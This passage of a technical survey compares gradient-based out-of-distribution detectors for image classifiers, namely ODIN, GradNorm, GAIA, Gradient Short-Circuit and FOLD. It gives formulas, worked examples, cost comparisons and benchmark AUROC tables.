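2. Make 20 copies of each with Gaussian noise of about 1% of the pixel range. Keep the copies that have the same predicted class and nearly the same softmax score.
3. Compute the weights on each copy, but combine them with the reconstruction errors of the original input.
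4. Compare the variance of the logarithm of the score among copies of one input with its variance among different familiar inputs.

The third step isolates the effect of the weights. Noise also changes the errors, because an autoencoder tends to remove it. With 784 pixels, noise of 1% adds about 0.08 to the plain squared error, which could hide the effect of the weights. A second run, with the errors recomputed and the weights held fixed, measures the effect of the changed errors.

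The result gives a rough idea of how much smoothing could help. Suppose the logarithms of the scores are normally distributed with equal variance for familiar and OOD inputs, and the AUROC is 0.92. If unstable weights cause 10% of the variance, removing all the instability would raise the AUROC only to about 0.93. If they cause half, the AUROC could rise to about 0.98. This assumes that smoothing leaves the average gap between the two groups unchanged, so the engineer still needs to measure the AUROC with the smoothed weights.

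Equal weights pass this check perfectly, as any constant map would, so passing it is not a reason to use gradient weights. If gradient weights do badly, that is still a reason to smooth or drop them.

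## Detection scores that do not treat the gradient as an explanation

An engineer who distrusts the saliency map can still use gradients for detection. Some detectors use only the size of a gradient, the signs of its components or the number of zeros in it, so the gradient doesn't have to rank the features correctly. Other detectors use no gradient, and the best of these do well on current benchmarks.

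### ODIN's small step along the gradient

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to the softmax baseline and called the result ODIN. One is to divide every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$S_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

Raising $T$ improved detection until about 100, after which it made little difference. A high temperature can help because it makes the score depend on the top logit's average lead over all the others, so a second logit close to the top one matters much less. For example, a photograph of a dog might have logits of 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for both car and truck, while an unfamiliar image has logits of 10, 7, 7 and 7. At $T = 1$, the dog photograph scores 0.73 and the unfamiliar image scores 0.87, so the unfamiliar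 image looks more normal. At $T = 1000$, the dog photograph scores higher, at 0.2513 against 0.2506.

The other change is a small step that raises the predicted class's score:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_y(x; T)\big)$$

ODIN then runs the classifier again on $\tilde{x}$ and flags the input if the top score is low. By the linear approximation,

$$\log S_y(\tilde{x}; T) \approx \log S_y(x; T) + \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x \log S_y(x; T)\|_1$$

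where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. An input with a larger gradient therefore gets a larger boost. In the earlier two-class example, with $T = 1$ and a step of 0.1, the logit difference rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and the softmax score from 0.924 to 0.940.

ODIN needs the correct sign for each derivative but not a faithful saliency map. It moves every pixel by the same amount, regardless of importance, and the resulting boost to the score depends only on the sum of the absolute derivatives, not on where the large ones are in the image.

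### Why larger gradients could harm a weighted error

The step helps because familiar images tend to have larger gradients. Liang and colleagues found that, with $T = 1000$, the sum of absolute derivatives was larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most OOD images. The difference remained between familiar and OOD images with the same softmax score.

This would raise an unnormalised weighted reconstruction error for familiar images relative to OOD images, the opposite of what a detector needs. Suppose a familiar image's gradient has the same pattern as an OOD image's but is twice as large. Because the weights are squared, the familiar image's score would be four times higher for the same reconstruction errors. The OOD image's errors would have to be more than twice as large for it to score higher.

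But the high temperature limits how far the finding applies to the 2021 detector of Cai and colleagues, which uses $T = 1$. At $T = 1000$, a logit that leads nine others by 20 has a softmax score of only 0.102, so there is practically no saturation. At $T = 1$, saturation shrinks the gradients of confidently classified images, which are more often familiar, and this works against the effect in the finding. If a familiar image has a softmax score of 0.99 and an OOD image has one of 0.90, the factor $S_y(1 - S_y)$ is nine times smaller for the familiar image. Its logit gradients would have to differ nine times as strongly between classes to compensate.

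Liang and colleagues also saw larger gradients for familiar images at $T = 1$, but reported this only for images with equal softmax scores, where saturation is equal too. So it is unclear which effect is larger overall. Comparing the sum of squared weights on familiar and OOD images would show which. Normalising the weights removes both effects.

### GradNorm

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, differentiate with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels. Their score, GradNorm, starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the softmax scores and the uniform distribution $u$, which gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. The divergence is zero if the classifier has no preference and grows as it becomes more confident. GradNorm is the sum of the absolute derivatives of this divergence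 with respect to $W$, the weights of the last layer:

$$G(x) = \left\|\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}(u \,\|\, S(x))}{\partial W}\right\|_1$$

For the last layer, the derivative has a simple form. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $S_k - 1/C$ when $T = 1$. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's features $h_i$, so the derivative with respect to the weight that connects feature $i$ to class $k$ is $h_i(S_k - 1/C)$. Adding up the absolute values gives

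$$G(x) = \sum_i |h_i| \;\times\; \sum_k \left|S_k - \frac{1}{C}\right|$$

Suppose the features are 2, 1 and 0, and three classes have softmax scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first sum is 3 and the second is 0.73, so GradNorm, their product, is 2.2. With flatter scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, GradNorm falls to 0.4.

GradNorm is larger for in-distribution inputs because they tend to have both larger features and more confident predictions, so the nonconformity score is its negative. This direction depends on the uniform target. If the target puts all its probability on the predicted class instead, the second sum becomes $2(1 - S_y)$, which shrinks as confidence rises. When Huang and colleagues tried this, in-distribution images had smaller gradients than out-of-distribution images, and the two groups overlapped much more.

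*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) describes GradNorm as using gradients of the log-likelihood, then cites evidence that gradients tend to be larger for OOD inputs. Both statements can be true of some gradient, but a reader could easily give GradNorm the wrong sign, which would turn an AUROC of 0.86 into 0.14. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) states the direction correctly.

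In Huang and colleagues' tests, summing the absolute values of the derivatives worked better than using norms that emphasise the largest ones, and the norm that keeps only the largest did worst. This agrees with the earlier worry about squaring saliency weights, though these gradients are of a different kind.

### Do the gradients add anything?

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the product formula for GradNorm contains no gradient. It needs only the features and softmax scores, which the forward pass already computes. They then ask whether any of several gradient scores does better than such simple quantities.

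They tested nine detectors on the six ordered pairs of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with the first dataset in each pair as familiar and the second as OOD. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.906, but its second factor alone, $\sum_k |S_k - 1/C|$, reached 0.935. The best gradient score was one of their own, ExGrad, which averages the gradient's size over labels drawn from the classifier's predicted probabilities. It reached 0.926, but the part of it that depends only on the softmax scores, $\sum_k S_k(1 - S_k)$, reached 0.933.

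They also doubt the usual explanation for why gradients should help. Lee and AlRegib argued in 2020 that an unfamiliar input should produce large gradients because the network would have to change a lot to learn it. GradNorm rests on the opposite expectation, although both methods use the same loss. If the 2020 argument were right, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than those from the last layer, since most of the network extracts features. But with GradNorm, using the whole network instead of just the last layer lowered the average AUROC from 0.906 to 0.892. Huang and colleagues had seen a larger drop on ImageNet, from 0.863 to 0.811.

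The algebra shows that GradNorm needs no backward pass. The evidence that the softmax scores alone work better is weaker, because results varied a lot between the six pairs, and on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues got 0.863 from the product and 0.817 from the softmax factor alone. The size of the features may therefore help on larger problems, but measuring it doesn't require a gradient either.

The argument doesn't carry over directly to the input gradient. That gradient passes through every layer, so it can't be computed from the last layer's features and outputs alone and could contain additional information. Experiments have to test whether this helps detection, and comparison with a score that uses only the softmax outputs is an easy control.

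### Abnormal patterns in the gradient

The two detectors in *GAIA* (2023) are unusual because they rely on saliency methods behaving differently on unfamiliar inputs. They use gradients with respect to a network's internal feature maps instead of the input pixels.

GAIA-Z differentiates the predicted class's logit and counts the derivatives that are not zero. If feature map $k$ in layer $l$ has $N_l$ cells, the score is

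$$\sqrt{\sum_{l,k} z_{lk}^2}, \qquad z_{lk} = \frac{\text{number of cells with a nonzero derivative}}{N_l}$$

OOD inputs have far fewer zero derivatives than familiar ones, especially in deep layers. If a familiar image has nonzero derivatives in 25% of one map and 50% of another, its score is 0.56. An OOD image with nonzero derivatives in 75% and 100% of those maps has a score of 1.25.

*GAIA* argues that a feature whose derivative is always zero has no importance, so many nonzero derivatives indicate a confused explanation. But the GAIA-Z score counts zeros at a single input, where a zero derivative doesn't rule out importance. It is safer to regard the score as a measure of how many paths through the ReLU units are active. It doesn't depend on the derivatives being faithful, and rearranging them within a map wouldn't change it.

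GAIA-Z depends on derivatives that are exactly zero. Replacing the ReLU units with softplus units to stabilise a saliency map would make almost every derivative nonzero, and the signal would disappear. GAIA-Z and softplus smoothing are therefore hard to combine in one backward pass.

GAIA-A uses the average derivative in each feature map instead. It sums the logarithms of all the classes' softmax scores and splits the gradient at the last feature map into an inner part and an output part. The value for each map is

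$$a_{lk} = \frac{|\text{average inner gradient}|}{\sqrt{|\text{average output gradient}|}}$$

and these values combine as in GAIA-Z. The division helps because the two parts respond to OOD inputs in opposite ways. On ImageNet, the inner part alone had an AUROC of 0.846 and the output part 0.845, compared with 0.919 for the combination. Using only the predicted class gave 0.781.

These results are from 2023 and predate the current benchmarks. With a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z scored 0.993, compared with 0.950 for the best competitor. On ImageNet it scored 0.869, below the best competitor, ASH, at 0.934. Both versions of GAIA did worse on vision transformers.

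### Removing the most sensitive features

Gradient Short-Circuit treats large gradients as a weakness. Gu and colleagues suspect that an OOD input often owes its high confidence to a few internal features that happen to have a strong effect on the predicted class. Their detector removes those features and checks how much of the confidence remains:

1. Compute $g = \partial f_y/\partial h$, the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the last hidden layer's features $h$.
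2. Set the 5% of features with the largest $|g_i|$ to zero, which gives $h'$.
3. Estimate the new logits as $f'_k = f_k + \nabla_h f_k \cdot (h' - h)$.
4. Compute $\log \sum_k e^{f'_k}$, known as the energy score, and flag the input if it is low.

Suppose the predicted logit is $3h_1 + h_2 + h_3$. An OOD input with features of 4, 1 and 1 has a logit of 14, and removing $h_1$ lowers it to 2. A familiar input with features of 2, 4 and 4 also has a logit of 14, but removing $h_1$ lowers it only to 8.

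In many networks, including the standard ResNet-50, the last hidden layer feeds directly into a linear layer. The gradient $g$ is then the predicted class's weights, so it is the same for every input assigned to that class. The estimate in the third step is exact, and neither the gradient nor the estimate requires backpropagation. The doubt that Igoe and colleagues raised about GradNorm also applies here. Because a linear layer has no kinks or saturation, the method can avoid most of the problems with saliency maps. But the gradient still shows sensitivity rather than contribution, so the method may remove a feature that was already zero.

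With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Gu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.936 over six OOD sets, compared with 0.744 for the softmax baseline and 0.845 for ODIN. Their ImageNet results are harder to trust because the figures for the softmax baseline, ODIN and several other detectors are identical to two decimal places for MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50. That is hardly possible for two different networks, so at least one set of comparisons is probably wrong.

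### Local flatness

The newest of these scores uses second derivatives. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) first measured how sharply a network's loss curves as its weights change, using the trace, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the trace was about 27,000 for familiar images, 47,000 for OOD images that are hard to detect and 61,000 for easier ones.

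Measuring this for every input would be slow, so their detector, FOLD, differentiates the energy score twice with respect to the last hidden layer's features. If $w_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$, and the last layer is linear, the trace works out as

$$\sum_k S_k \|w_k - \bar{w}\|^2, \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_k S_k w_k$$

This is the variance of the classes' weights under the predicted probabilities. It is large when the classifier spreads probability across classes with very different weights, and close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability. Computing it requires only the softmax scores and the fixed weights, with no backward pass or importance map.

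With two classes, the trace reduces to $S(1 - S)\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$. The factor that shrinks a weighted reconstruction error when the softmax saturates is therefore present here as well, and a confident OOD input again looks too normal. Park and colleagues reduce the effect by shortening long feature vectors before computing the softmax scores:

$$\tilde{h} = \frac{h}{\|h\|^\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

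Suppose the logit difference is $2h_1 + 0.5h_2$. Without this correction, features of $(1, 1)$ give a trace of 0.30, and features of $(4, 4)$ give 0.00019. With $\alpha = 1$, both give 0.53. But the length of the features also helps to identify familiar inputs, so removing it completely can make detection worse. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.878 without the correction, 0.622 with $\alpha = 1$, and 0.887 with a smaller $\alpha$.

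### What each score costs

Gu and colleagues timed several detectors on single images, and the table uses their timings for ODIN and Gradient Short-Circuit. The last row is the gradient-weighted error, for comparison.

| Score | What it differentiates | With respect to | Cost per input | Needs a faithful map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Logarithm of the top softmax score, at temperature $T$ | Pixels | About 3 times the softmax baseline | No, only the right signs |
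| GradNorm | Divergence from uniform scores | Last-layer weights | Little more than a forward pass | No |
| GAIA-Z | Predicted class's logit | Internal feature maps | A forward and a backward pass | No |
| GAIA-A | Sum of the logarithms of all softmax scores | Internal feature maps | A forward and a backward pass | No |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | Predicted class's logit | Last hidden layer's features | About 2 times the softmax baseline | No, but sensitive features must drive false confidence |
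| FOLD | Energy score, twice | Last hidden layer's features | About one forward pass | No |
| Gradient-weighted error | Softmax score | Pixels | A forward and a backward pass, plus the reconstructions | Yes, if the weights are to mark what the classifier uses |

### Current benchmark results

The early results for these methods are mostly of historical interest. In 2017, ODIN raised the AUROC from 0.953 to 0.991 for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on crops of unfamiliar photographs, but Liang and colleagues had tuned it on 1,000 images from each OOD set. When they trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on the other 20, the AUROC rose only from 0.766 to 0.778. In 2021, GradNorm reached an AUROC of 0.863 on ImageNet, compared with 0.793 for the softmax baseline and 0.826 for ODIN.

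Gradient scores are now a small minority in benchmark studies. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors and classifies only GradNorm as a gradient method. It groups ODIN with methods based on the classifier's output, while the survey by Lu and colleagues groups it with methods based on features.

The table gives AUROCs from the 2026 comparison by Park and colleagues, averaged over the OOD sets for each familiar dataset. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. ViM combines the energy score with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. That part is the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder applied to features instead of pixels.

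| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.816 | 0.844 |
| ODIN | 0.863 | 0.795 | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.841 |
| ASH | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.893 | 0.887 | 0.838 |
| ViM | 0.919 | 0.795 | 0.862 | 0.844 | 0.855 |
| KNN | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.826 | 0.862 |
| FOLD, fixed $\alpha$ | 0.925 | 0.819 | 0.887 | 0.857 | 0.872 |
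| FOLD, automatic $\alpha$ | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.884 | 0.844 | 0.862 |

ODIN now does no better on average than the baseline it was meant to improve on. FOLD leads this selection, but its advantage depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ chosen from familiar images alone, as it would have to be without OOD examples, FOLD's average was the same as KNN's.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of dataset. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested detectors on four ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and RegNet and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. GEN measures how evenly the softmax scores are spread over the classes. PRO takes small gradient steps like ODIN, but it lowers the classifier's confidence instead of raising it, because confidence in OOD inputs is expected to be easier to reduce.

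| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.806 | 0.871 | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.823 |
| ODIN | 0.821 | 0.894 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 0.781 |
| PRO | 0.810 | 0.898 | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| ViM | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.849 | 0.842 | 0.854 |
| GEN | 0.833 | 0.928 | 0.838 | 0.850 | 0.862 |

ODIN improves on the baseline for both convolutional networks but scores well below it on the transformers. The gradient step is probably not the main cause, because the energy score, which uses no gradient, also drops to 0.707 on ViT-B/16. GradNorm does even worse, with an AUROC of 0.569 on RegNet. It also did worse than the softmax baseline in the CIFAR tests in *GAIA*, scoring 0.714 against the baseline's 0.895 for a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10.

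CADRef has the highest average in the study by Gursoy and Mansard, at 0.871. It compares an input's features with the average features of its predicted class and, like GEN and ViM, uses no gradient. Neither 2026 comparison includes GAIA, Gradient Short-Circuit or a gradient-weighted reconstruction error, so how they would rank is unknown. An engineer considering gradient weights could start with GEN, which needs only the softmax scores, and use the weights only if they catch OOD inputs that GEN misses at the same false-alarm rate.
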